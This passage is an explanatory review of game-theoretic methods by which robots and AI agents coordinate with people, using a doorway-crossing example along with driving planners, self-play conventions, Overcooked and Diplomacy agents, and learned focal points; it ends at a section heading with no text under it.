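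An incomplete list of partner types can work well if it is close enough to the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their agent in a simulated game in which three players collect food from a grid and need each other's help for some of it. The list contained four simple rules, such as "go to the nearest food", for players who can see the whole grid. The teammates could see only part of it, and some learned as they played, so none of their true types was on the list. The agent was still more than twice as efficient as three algorithms that learn without such a list, and more than three times as efficient when it gave recent actions more weight. It finished the task in 83% of runs, compared with 73% to 75% for the other algorithms. The six people who played the same games always finished.

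This was a fairly mild test of a wrong list, since many of the teammates followed the listed rules with worse eyesight, and the ones that learned often came to behave like one of those rules. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also let the agent build new types from the behaviour it observed, but this didn't significantly improve its efficiency, because the list already covered similar behaviour.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested the method on 427 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012. Of these, 186 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, but both earn more if they cooperate (3 each) than if they defect (1 each). The agent used a short handwritten list of types and earned about as much as a competing learning algorithm, but the combined payoff of agent and human was significantly higher.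 The researchers' explanation is that the agent influenced what people expected, so that both players ended up cooperating. The result suggests that a short list can be good enough for real people, at least when they have only two actions.

### Two explanations for going first

Even if a robot's list includes the right type, the robot may be unable to identify it. For example, a person who goes first at the door may be in a hurry or may expect the robot to wait.

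Let *V* be what going first is worth to the person, and *r* the probability they give to the robot going. Going is then worth −10*r* + *V*(1 − *r*) to them on average, and waiting is worth 2*r*. Going is better if *r* is below *V*/(*V* + 12), which is the familiar 0.2 when *V* is 3. Seeing the person go tells the robot only that *r* is below this limit, and that isn't enough to determine both *r* and *V*. The following two people, for example, both go:

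| | In a hurry | Expects the robot to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going first (*V*) | 12 | 3 |
| Belief that the robot will go (*r*) | 40% | 10% |
| Average payoff from going | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Average payoff from waiting | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the robot considered the two explanations equally likely before, it should still do so afterwards. To tell them apart, it needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. Suppose the robot rolls forward a little at the next door, and either person would then believe there is a 45% chance that the robot will go. The person in a hurry still goes, because their limit is 50%. The other person now waits.

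The robot could also watch the person when nobody else is near the door. Their expectations of robots don't matter then, so if they run, they probably value time. It would also help to watch them on a day when they have plenty of time. If they still go first, they probably expect the robot to wait. Bajari and colleagues' method for estimating payoffs starts with extreme cases for a similar reason.

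People may also differ in how much they care about the other player. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, use a model from psychology in which each player minimises

cos θ × own cost + sin θ × the other player's cost.

The angle θ is the player's social value orientation. It is 0° for a selfish person, 45° for someone who gives both players' costs equal weight, and 90° for a pure altruist. The driving model by Schwarting and co-authors estimates this angle from how people merge or turn across traffic.

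At the door, this kind of altruism makes little difference. A selfish person goes if they think the robot is less than 20% likely to go. That threshold is 17% for someone who weights both payoffs equally and 13% for a pure altruist. Even an altruist who is 90% sure the robot will wait goes first, because waiting would only hold both of them up. A robot therefore shouldn't conclude that someone is selfish just because they go first. Spite has a much bigger effect, because at −45° a person cares about their own payoff minus the robot's, which makes going best whatever the robot does.

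### When the partner is learning too

A robot can misjudge a person's payoffs if it assumes that the person already knows what the robot wants. Suppose the robot plans to go with a probability of 40% and assumes that the person knows this. The person expects the robot to go only 10% of the time and values going first at the usual 3, so they go. But someone who knew about the 40% would go only if they valued going first at more than 8. The robot therefore concludes that the person is in a great hurry, when in fact they went because they underestimated how likely the robot was to go.

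Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, developed a method called N-PACE to avoid this mistake. Each car in their driving simulations has a hidden number for how aggressive it is. A car that uses N-PACE keeps two estimates, one of the other car's number and one of what the other car currently believes its own number to be. Every tenth of a second, it does the following:

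1. It solves the game with its own true number and its estimate of the other car's, and acts on the result.
2. It solves the game again with both estimates, which tells it what the other car should do and what the other car expects it to do.
3. It compares the first prediction with what the other car did, and updates its estimate of that car's number.
4. It compares the second prediction with what it did itself, and works out how the other car's opinion of it must have changed.

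Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 encounters between two cars at a junction, varying how aggressive each car was. There were 12 collisions when each car assumed that the other already knew its aggressiveness level, but only 4 when both used N-PACE. There were none when both cars actually knew each other's levels. There were also none in most versions where each car adjusted its driving to make its own level easier to infer.

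The method looks less promising for strangers because it requires knowing how the partner learns and what the partner believed at the start. This was easy in the simulations, where both cars ran the same program. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that people's learning rules may be unknown, and they did not test the method with people. N-PACE also explains behaviour by costs and beliefs about costs. It has no separate way to represent somebody who goes first because they expect a different equilibrium of the same game, so it may misclassify a person with a different habit as aggressive.

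### People who usually choose the better action

Everyone in these doorway examples picks the better action for certain, however small the advantage. Quantal response is a more forgiving model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. McKelvey and Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this idea in 1995. In the most common version, the probability that the person goes is

e^(β × payoff from going) ÷ (e^(β × payoff from going) + e^(β × payoff from waiting)).

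The number β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better action.

Suppose the person fully expects the robot to go. Going is then worth −10 to them and waiting 2, so they should wait. The table shows how often they go anyway and what each action is worth to the robot:

| β | Person goes anyway | Robot's payoff from going | Robot's payoff from waiting |
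|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −3.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 23% | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 1.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.97 | 0.00 |

The robot should go only if β is above about 0.12. Below that, it should wait, even though it knows the person expects it to go first. So identifying the right equilibrium is not enough if people often fail to play their part in it.

Quantal response also lets us calculate how strong the evidence from the last two doors was. At β = 0.5, a person in a hurry goes at the first door 77% of the time, and a person who expects the robot to wait goes 68% of the time, so seeing someone go favours the hurry explanation by only 1.1 to 1. At the second door, where the robot has rolled forward, the probabilities are 65% and 13%, so seeing them go again favours hurry by almost 5 to 1.

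In a quantal response *equilibrium*, both players choose noisily and both know it. This can reduce the number of equilibria without improving the outcome. At β = 0.2, the doorway game has only one such equilibrium, in which each player goes 37% of the time, they collide in 14% of encounters, and each gets −0.22 on average. The robot has no reason to copy human noise, so it should use quantal response to predict the person and then choose its own best action.

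### Choosing without trusted probabilities

If the robot doesn't trust its list of types or its value of β, it can choose the action with the best worst case, known as the maximin action. At the door, this action is to wait or, if there is another corridor, to take that detour for a certain payoff of 1.

A player using maximin prepares for every possible behaviour, however unlikely. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, propose a compromise called a strategically robust equilibrium. Each player chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff when the other player's behaviour may differ from their equilibrium strategy by up to a distance ε. At ε = 0 the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and for large ε each player uses a maximin strategy.

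The distance between two behaviours comes from optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In the simplest version, all actions are equally far apart, so ε is the largest share of probability that the partner might shift to other actions. If the robot expects the person to wait and uses ε = 0.1, it prepares for any probability from 0% to 10% that the person goes instead.

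With the detour available, the robot's worst-case payoff from going first is 3 − 13ε. It should therefore go first if ε is below about 0.15 and take the detour if ε is higher.

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate their concept with a parent and child who want to cross a street as a driverless car approaches. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. Keeping its speed is best for the car if the family waits, slowing down is slightly worse, and stopping is worth nothing. If the family crosses in front of the car at full speed, the car gets −50 and the family −100. A collision after the car has slowed down carries a much smaller penalty.

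The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one the car keeps its speed and the family waits, and in the other the car stops and the family crosses. Neither includes slowing down, because a car that was certain the family would wait would keep its speed, and one that was certain they would cross would stop. There is also a mixed equilibrium. The list changes as ε rises:

| ε | Strategically robust equilibria |
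|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | Keep speed and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Slow down and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Slow down and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

For most values of ε, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. Slowing down protects the car if the family unexpectedly crosses, and waiting protects the family if the car fails to detect them. When ε is very high, both players are so cautious that neither moves.

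Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down here, but their evidence is the calculation itself, which uses payoffs they made up. This is also an equilibrium only if the family reasons the same way, and real pedestrians may not. Slowing down can benefit the car even if they don't. If just 3% of families cross when they were expected to wait, slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff, with less variation, than keeping its speed.

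### The price of robustness

When families wait as expected, the car's payoff from slowing down is almost as high as from keeping its speed. If it stopped, it would lose the whole benefit of driving past them. A robot can therefore guard against unexpected behaviour with little loss of payoff if it has an action that is nearly as good as its best one and much safer.

The robot loses more by being cautious at the door. If the person reliably waits, the detour gives the robot 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2 points in every encounter. The detour is worth that loss only if at least 15% of people go when the robot expects them to wait. If there is no detour, a cautious robot and a person who is also waiting end up in a standoff.

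Robustness can even raise both players' payoffs. One of the examples in Lanzetti and colleagues is an inspection game between a worker and an employer, with the worker's payoff first:

| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker shirks** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Worker works** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, and their average payoffs are 5 and −2.5. With ε = 0.1, the worker prepares for slightly more inspection than expected, and the employer for slightly more shirking. The worker then shirks only 40% of the time, the employer inspects only 40% of the time, and their average payoffs rise to 5.4 and −1.4. The players make no such gain in the doorway game without a detour. Once ε is above 0.2, both go with probability 2/15 and get 0.4 each, the same as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

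A designer who uses this method still needs some idea of how people behave to choose ε. In the street example, the car should keep its speed only if it is confident that fewer than 3% of families will cross unexpectedly. If it starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, it needs to see about 100 families in a row wait before it can be 95% sure of that. A car new to the street has no such record, but it loses little by slowing down while it collects one.

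## When should the agent follow, lead or test its partner?

So far the robot has mostly tried to predict the person's behaviour. But most people look up when they reach a door, and what they do next depends partly on what they see the robot doing. The robot can make its own choice clear and let the person adapt, or it can adapt to the person. It can also make a small move to see how the person reacts, or announce what it is going to do.

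### Leading

A commitment is a choice that one player makes before the other decides, and can't easily take back. A robot that has already rolled into the doorframe has committed to going. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the other the follower. The leader picks the action that gives it the highest payoff, given that the follower will then choose a best response. The result is called the Stackelberg outcome. A robot that leads at the doorway goes, because the person then waits and the robot gets 3, instead of the 2 it would get by waiting.

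Leading works only if the person notices in time. Let *m* be the chance that the person doesn't notice and goes too. Leading is then worth 3(1 − *m*) − 10*m*, or 3 − 13*m*. If the robot visibly stands aside instead, it gets 2, provided the person accepts the offer. Leading is therefore better only if *m* is below 1/13, or about 7.7%.

That limit is much stricter than the 20% threshold from the original game, where a robot that waited got nothing if the person also waited. If the robot visibly stands aside, the person goes instead, so waiting is worth more. The limit has to cover inattentive people as well as those who see the robot and still push ahead, or who committed themselves a moment earlier. In the laboratory game with two discs of nearly equal value, about 23% of players ignored the cue, which is three times the limit. If a collision were only a harmless bump with a payoff of −1,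 the limit would rise to 25%.

A planner that models people as perfect followers leaves out *m*. It predicts that another driver will brake whenever the car cuts in, because braking is the best response, so cutting in always looks worthwhile. A leader model can thus produce aggressive driving even though nobody designed the car to be aggressive. Experience may not correct the model, because most drivers do brake as predicted, and the dangerous exception, a driver who doesn't see the car, is rare.

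### When both players adapt

If both players follow, they can repeatedly fail to coordinate, even though following seems safer. Suppose the robot and the person meet every day, and each chooses the best response to what the other did the day before. If both wait on Monday, both expect the other to wait on Tuesday, so both go and collide. On Wednesday both wait again. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and they average −5.

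A longer memory helps only if chance leads the players to act differently. Under a learning rule called fictitious play, each player instead responds to the share of all past encounters in which the other went. Both wait on the first day and go on the second. Each has then seen the other go half the time, so both wait until the sixth day, when that share has fallen to exactly 20% and going is as good as waiting. If both always settle such ties the same way, they collide once in every five encounters and average −2. If each tosses a coin, there is a 50% chance that only one of them goes. That player then keeps going because the other has rarely gone, while the other keeps waiting.

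Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove a similar result for games without conflict. Players with limited memory may fail to coordinate with each other, while players who remember everything almost surely succeed.

The coin toss works because it gives the two players different histories, so each has a role. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences can do this deliberately. The players randomise until they happen to coordinate, then use that success as a precedent. In some of the paper's examples, players even take early actions that are bad in themselves, hoping to create a useful precedent.

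The doorway game shows why this can make sense. If two players meet only once and both go with the same probability, their average payoff is highest when that probability is 1/6. If they will meet every day for a long time and can coordinate after their first success, each should go with a probability of about 0.31. This lowers their average payoff in each early encounter from 0.42 to 0.11, but raises the chance of setting a precedent in that encounter from 28% to 43%.

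Both players still have to interpret a precedent the same way. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, point out that one success is consistent with both repeating the same actions and swapping roles, and that rationality alone doesn't favour either. If the robot went first on Monday and plans to do so again on Tuesday, but the person thinks it is now their turn, they will collide. More successes don't remove the ambiguity, because any finite record fits many patterns. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one.

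A conflict of interest can actually help here. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, finds that when players disagree slightly about who should get the better role, there is often a single best convention for using the precedent. Suppose the robot and the person will meet exactly twice, and play the mixed equilibrium in the second encounter if they fail in the first:

| Convention after one player goes first | Chance that each goes in the first encounter | Chance of a collision in the first encounter | Total payoff to each |
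|---|---|---|---|
| The same player goes first again | 29% | 8.5% | 1.45 |
| They swap | 24% | 5.7% | 1.50 |

Both players compete harder for the better role if the winner keeps it, because winning is then worth more. Taking turns lowers the stakes. Players who understood this could settle on taking turns without discussing it, although a pedestrian who meets someone at a doorway is unlikely to work it out on the spot.

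The simpler remedy is for the robot to be the player that doesn't adapt. This fits the study of the two arms, where the adaptive planner had more safety stops with real people than the robots with fixed strategies did.

### How fast should a machine adapt?

How fast a machine adapts can also decide who leads. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) told people to keep a circle as small as possible by moving a cursor in 25-second trials. The circle's size was the person's cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on a machine action the person couldn't see. The machine had a different cost and kept moving towards its own best response. At the slower settings, it closed a small fraction α of the remaining gap at each update, and at α = 1 it closed the whole gap at once.

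The researchers chose the costs so that the person would end up at −0.25 in the Nash equilibrium and at +0.25 in the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader. Thirty people played each version of the game. In the main one, the typical result was:

| Machine's adaptation rate α | Where people ended up |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | near the Nash equilibrium |
| 0.01 | about halfway |
| 0.1 | near the outcome they would choose as leader |

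A very slow machine is almost fixed from the person's point of view. The person finds the best reply to it, the machine slowly moves towards the best reply to the person, and they settle at the Nash equilibrium. If the machine reacts at once, the person sees the result of each move with the machine's reaction already included. By looking for the smallest circle, the person finds the best position for a leader without knowing that they are leading or even that there is another player. People's costs fell as the machine got faster.

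Results from a second display support this explanation. The display showed people what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. Isa and colleagues found that it shifted people's choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, as one would expect if it encouraged them to ignore the machine's reactions.

The result confirms an earlier experiment by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, with 20 people and a simpler version of the game. They also tested a more worrying algorithm on another 20 people. This machine used a rule for reacting to the person, tried it at two slightly different strengths, and adjusted the strength in the direction that gave the machine a better outcome. After ten rounds of adjustment, people's actions had shifted towards the machine's ideal outcome, which was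 worse for them, even though they had responded sensibly throughout. The algorithm never estimated what people wanted, so a designer could build such a machine without intending to manipulate anybody.

These games have only one Nash equilibrium, so the experiments are about who leads, not which of several equilibria people expect. The lesson probably still applies at the doorway, though. A robot that instantly makes way for any movement teaches people to go first. If a robot instead varies how firmly it holds its course and keeps whatever gets it through sooner, it will learn to push in if people keep giving way.

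### Testing

A robot that doesn't know what the person expects can probe, which means taking an action partly to learn from the response. Suppose that the robot and the person are still a few metres from the door, and the robot is 70% sure that the person expects it to go first. If it simply waits at the door, its average payoff is 0.6. But it could first speed up a little, see whether the person slows down, and then decide. The value of this depends on how differently the two kinds of people respond:

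| Slows down if they expect the robot to go first | Slows down if they expect to go first | Robot's average payoff after the test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot's belief rises from 70% to 91% if the person slows down, so the robot goes. Otherwise the belief falls to 23% and the robot waits. In the last row, slowing down raises the belief only to 78%, but the robot needs more than 80% to go. The test doesn't help there, because the robot waits whatever it sees.

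Even the best of these tests gives the robot a lower payoff than the 2 it gets by visibly standing aside. To do better, a test would have to identify both kinds of people correctly about 88% of the time, even if running it didn't reduce the payoff. Testing makes more sense when the robot will meet the same person repeatedly, because once it knows what they expect, it averages 2.7 per encounter and soon makes up for what it lost by testing.

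Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, build probing into a planner for cars. It works in a loop:

1. The car keeps a probability for each of three intentions of the other driver: aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Each intention covers several ways of moving, such as braking gently or suddenly.
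2. It updates these probabilities from the other car's motion.
3. It looks for an action that should leave its belief less uncertain and that also steers the encounter towards a cooperative outcome.
4. It rejects actions that are too risky, judging by the average cost of the worst simulated futures. In the best-performing version, these were the worst 5 out of 100.

The planner measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. (The published formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would favour uncertainty, but the text makes the intention clear.) Even the useless test in the last row of the table would reduce entropy on average, so a planner that rewards lower entropy may spend time learning things that can't change its decision.

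In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the car succeeded in 96% of lane merges and 94% of crossings at a junction without signals. Three earlier planners succeeded in 82% to 92% of merges and 78% to 88% of crossings. The car also merged in 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the fastest earlier planner, and left smaller gaps to other vehicles. Chakravarty and colleagues consider the smaller gaps a deliberate and safe way to gain efficiency.

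It is much less clear whether the probes would be safe on a real road, because the other drivers were simulated and reacted to them predictably. An agent that leads also assumes that its partner will react predictably. The planner sometimes failed in dense, fast traffic, where it misread aggressive drivers, chose an unsafe path and in some cases crashed.

The junction scenario also shows how easily a test becomes a commitment. Two cars arrive at the same moment, and the planner edges forward. The other driver assumes the planner's car will cross first, and yields. That resolves the encounter, but the planner can't tell whether the driver already meant to yield. If it records the episode as evidence that drivers here let it go first, it will overestimate how often they would do so unprompted.

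### Talking before acting

Talking to the partner first may not help. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and in 1990 Robert Aumann gave an example in which it should achieve nothing. Two players get 9 each if both take a risky action and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who plans to play safe therefore gets 8 rather than 7 if the other takes the risk. Like the stag hunters who all propose hunting stag, both players would promise to take the risk whatever they planned to do, so the promise would carry no information.

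Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using Aumann's payoffs and two milder versions. In each pair, one player could send a written message about what they intended to do:

| | Promised to take the risk | Both took the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 16% |
| Message first, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Choice first, then message | 82% | 38% |

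When the message came first, 94% of those who promised to take the risk did so. With Aumann's payoffs, taking the risk is worthwhile if the partner is at least 87.5% likely to do the same, so the receivers were right to trust the promise. Aumann's argument is stronger when the sender chooses before sending the message, because the message can then only influence the partner. In those sessions, senders who promised the risky action had taken it 7% of the time in one group and every time in another.

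Charness also checked whether people felt bound by what they had written. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% promised to cooperate, but only about one in eight of them did. A promise helps when the sender gains by keeping it if the partner believes it, but it hardly helps when the sender always earns more by breaking it.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply at the doorway, because a robot that secretly plans to wait has no reason to announce that it is going. A person who believed it would also wait, and both would get 0. The danger is that both announce the same thing. One should therefore speak and the other listen, as in the earlier experiment where one player sent a message and 96% of encounters ended in that player's favour.

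The person's reply can still be useful if the robot has misjudged what they want. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) looks for agreements that survive another round of talk, meaning that the players can't use it to move to an equilibrium that is better for them. If a robot offers to stand aside for someone who would rather stay and finish a phone call, the offer fails this test, and the person can wave the robot through.

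*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on machines that talk in such games. The study first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The most successful, S++, chooses among a set of simple strategies, some of which bully the partner while others offer a fair deal and punish departures from it. It keeps a strategy only if the strategy's possible payoff still meets a target that the algorithm adjusts as it plays. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but with people it reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't reliably cooperate with each other either.

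The researchers then built a new version, S#, which turns its current strategy into ready-made messages, such as a proposal or a threat, and favours strategies that fit the partner's last proposal. In the final study, 66 people played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards alternation, without knowing whether their partner was human. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# did better still, mainly because they kept their promises and, unlike many people, didn't abandon cooperation once they had established it.

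These results may not transfer directly to a robot at a door, which can't hide that it is a robot and rarely gets 50 rounds with the same person. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later paper on the same algorithm, confirms how much depends on the messages, reporting that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them. The study used a block-sharing game in which one fair solution is safe but wasteful, another is efficient but needs trust, and others are efficient but favour one player. Two players who are equally willing to cooperate can therefore have different solutions in mind.

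### Who should get the better equilibrium?

Leading, testing and talking can all help the robot go first, but that doesn't mean it should. Both pure equilibria of the doorway game have a total payoff of 5, so neither is more efficient.

There is a good case for always yielding. The robot loses one point per encounter, people learn the rule easily, and if something goes wrong, the robot is unlikely to have been forcing its way through. The person is also the one who can get hurt. But the loss may fall on someone else, such as a patient waiting for the medicine the robot carries. The losses also add up at a busy door. If the robot loses another point for each person who passes, letting three people through uses up the whole value of going first. And people who know that a robot always yields can step in front of it whenever they like.

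Taking turns gives each player 2.5 on average. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) shows that if players in the same position must follow the same strategy, any efficient solution has to treat them equally. People often start taking turns on their own. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites a study in which players took turns in more than 80% of repeated battles of the sexes, whereas up to 60% of one-shot games ended in a mismatch. Strangers who meet only once would need a shared signal such as the lamp, and each would have to accept that someone else will get the turn they gave up.

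Following local custom works better with strangers, because they already know what to expect. If the custom is that the nearer player goes first, each player gets the better role about as often as they are nearer. But custom can be unfair, as the Swedish experiment on partners' gender showed, and a robot would be wrong to copy an unfair custom even though that would make it predictable.

There may also be no custom yet for robots. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, fitted a learning model to the minimum-effort experiments and related ones. Players began very unsure what the others would do and gradually learned to predict it, but by then their early, partly random choices had helped lock the group into one equilibrium. The first robots in a town may have a similar influence. If they always stand aside, people will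 get used to walking through without looking, and a later robot that tries to lead will have a chance of going unnoticed well above 1 in 13.

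## Do trained agents pick equilibria that people can join?

The first robots in a town may set a custom more or less by accident. A program can also pick up an accidental custom earlier, during training. In self-play, it learns only by playing with copies of itself. It tries actions and repeats the ones that earn high rewards, but it gets no information about what a person would have done.

### How self-play settles on a convention

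Suppose one program controls the robots on both sides of the door, north and south, and at first has each side go half the time. Going then averages −3.5 and waiting 1, so the program learns to go less often on both sides. Eventually, random variation leaves one side, say the south, going less than 20% of the time. Going is now better than waiting for the north side, so it goes more often, which gives the south side even more reason to wait. After enough training, the north side always goes first. Another training run with different random numbers could just as easily end with the south side going first.

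Each program averages 2.5 per encounter with its own copies if it plays both sides equally often. But when the two programs meet each other, both go half the time and both wait half the time, so they average −5. A person who follows the rule that the nearer player goes first is also a bad match for either program. If distance is unrelated to side, the person and the program average −1.25 each, the same as two players who each toss a private coin. More training won't help, because the program already earns as much as it can with its copies.

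Self-play works in chess because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* that self-play does much worse in cooperative games, where the agents tend to develop rigid habits.

The best-known demonstration uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn a joint score for the dishes they deliver. They must settle who fetches what and which way to walk around the counter. Carroll and co-authors (2019) found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated recorded human play. Agents trained with such an imitator did better with that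 program than the self-play agents did. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

When there is no data about the partner, an agent can still avoid conventions that a stranger couldn't guess. Hu and co-authors (2020) developed a training method called Other-Play for this, and illustrate it with a lever game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same one, they both get 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, but two programs from separate runs would choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of about 0.11. In Other-Play, the program trains with a partner for whom the nine equivalent levers have been shuffled. It can rely only on the tenth, so it learns to pull that one and gets 0.9 with anybody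 who reasons the same way.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner never met in training. Other-Play improved it considerably in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, both between separately trained agents and between agents and people.

Other-Play helps much less at the doorway because it can't favour either player. The best it can find is the symmetric strategy that team reasoning recommends, which gives each player only about 0.42. It would also ignore distance if the payoffs don't depend on it, because "the nearer player goes first" and "the farther player goes first" would then be equally good. A person would probably think of only the first. Other-Play removes conventions that strangers couldn't work out from the payoffs, and these include many human customs.

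### Tying training to human play

Researchers met the same problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their moves in secret and depend on informal alliances. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, these players have conflicting interests. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and co-authors used self-play, without any human games, to train an agent for "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents whose training had started from human data. The paper presents this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

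Their next agents, in 2022, still learned by self-play but paid a penalty for straying from a model of human play. In this approach, the probability of an action is proportional to

(how often people take it) × e^(payoff ÷ λ).

With a small λ, the agent mostly follows the payoffs, and with a large one it mostly copies people.

The doorway game shows how this can select an equilibrium. Suppose that, in recordings of people at doors, the nearer person goes 90% of the time and the farther one 10%. With λ = 2, self-play has only one possible outcome, in which the nearer copy goes 98% of the time and the farther one almost never. The human data rules out the opposite convention, and the payoffs make people's own convention more reliable. With λ = 1, the opposite convention is also possible, though less reliable, with the farther copy going about 66% of the time and the nearer one less than 1%.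 Training would still end at the human convention if it started from human behaviour, but might not if it started elsewhere.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, the two new agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, a related agent that negotiates in English, finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. These results show that an agent can fit human expectations while pursuing its own interests. However, they came from a game with a large archive of human play, and nobody has a comparable archive of people meeting robots at doors.

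### Preparing for many kinds of partner

Another approach is to train with many different partners and work out during play which of them a stranger resembles. Li and colleagues call their version TALENTS. It is a relative of the methods that choose from a handwritten list of partner types, but it learns the list:

1. The researchers train a varied population of programs, some with extra rewards for particular chores such as boiling rice or washing dishes, and record them playing together.
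2. A neural network compresses each stretch of play into a few numbers from which it can predict the player's next actions. A standard algorithm then sorts these summaries into clusters, and each cluster counts as one strategy.
3. The agent trains with artificial partners generated from the clusters. It knows which cluster each partner comes from, so it can learn a different response to each.
4. With a stranger, the agent starts by giving every cluster the same weight. It updates the weights after each of the stranger's actions, much as the list-based methods do, and responds to the cluster with the highest weight.

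Step 4 is the most-probable-equilibrium rule applied to strategies, so it takes no account of how costly each possible mistake would be.

After every action, the update also redistributes a small share of the weight equally among all the clusters. With two clusters and a share of 5%, for example, neither cluster can fall below 2.5% or rise above 97.5%. This lets the agent detect fairly quickly when a partner changes strategy. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a test game, a version without redistribution stayed fixed on the first partner's strategy, and its score dropped.

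Li and colleagues compared TALENTS with two other agents. GAMMA also trains with generated partners, and the simpler baseline learns one response to a whole population. These are the average scores with simulated partners that none of the agents had met:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
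| Forced coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

The layout of the forced coordination kitchen gives each cook a fixed set of tasks. The researchers suspect that agents built to adapt to all sorts of partners, including uncooperative ones, are at a disadvantage when each cook only has to stick to a role.

They also collected data from 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents. People rated it as more trustworthy and easier to work with than the simpler baseline, but not significantly more so than GAMMA. Judging by the reported statistics, exclusions reduced the sample to about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings. The researchers limited the agents to the speed of an average human player, so the agents lacked the speed advantage that the robot had in the study of the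 two arms.

This is good evidence that an agent can adapt to unfamiliar people within a few minutes. But both cooks in Overcooked always get the same score, so neither has a reason to hold out for a different equilibrium. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method would work when a robot and a person both want to go first.

### Learning focal points from people

An agent can also learn directly what people find salient. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2011) did this for games in which an agent and a person must choose the same option without communicating. They didn't train their program on the raw description of each option. They first described the options by properties that tend to make something a focal point, using four that Kraus and co-authors had proposed in 2000:

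- uniqueness: it is the only option with some feature
- uniqueness complement: it is the only option without some feature
- centrality: the other options lie symmetrically around it
- extremeness: it has the most or the least of something

The program then learned from people's choices how much each property matters. It predicted choices better than programs that learned from the raw descriptions and better than fixed focal-point rules. The formula for paving contracts similarly uses an equilibrium's features to determine its probability, but the features here concern how options look to people instead of the options' payoffs.

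Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, generalize the idea with a salience function, which assigns every equilibrium of a game a score of zero or more. The equilibrium with the highest score is the focal point, and the scores can also serve as a probability distribution over the equilibria. Two players with different salience functions may have no focal point in common. They can still agree if only one option has no equivalents, as with the tenth lever in Hu and co-authors' game.

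The definition doesn't cover where the scores come from. Aharon and colleagues regard the function as unknown and highly dependent on context, so they measure how often players choose the same thing rather than estimating the function.

### Do language models find the same options salient?

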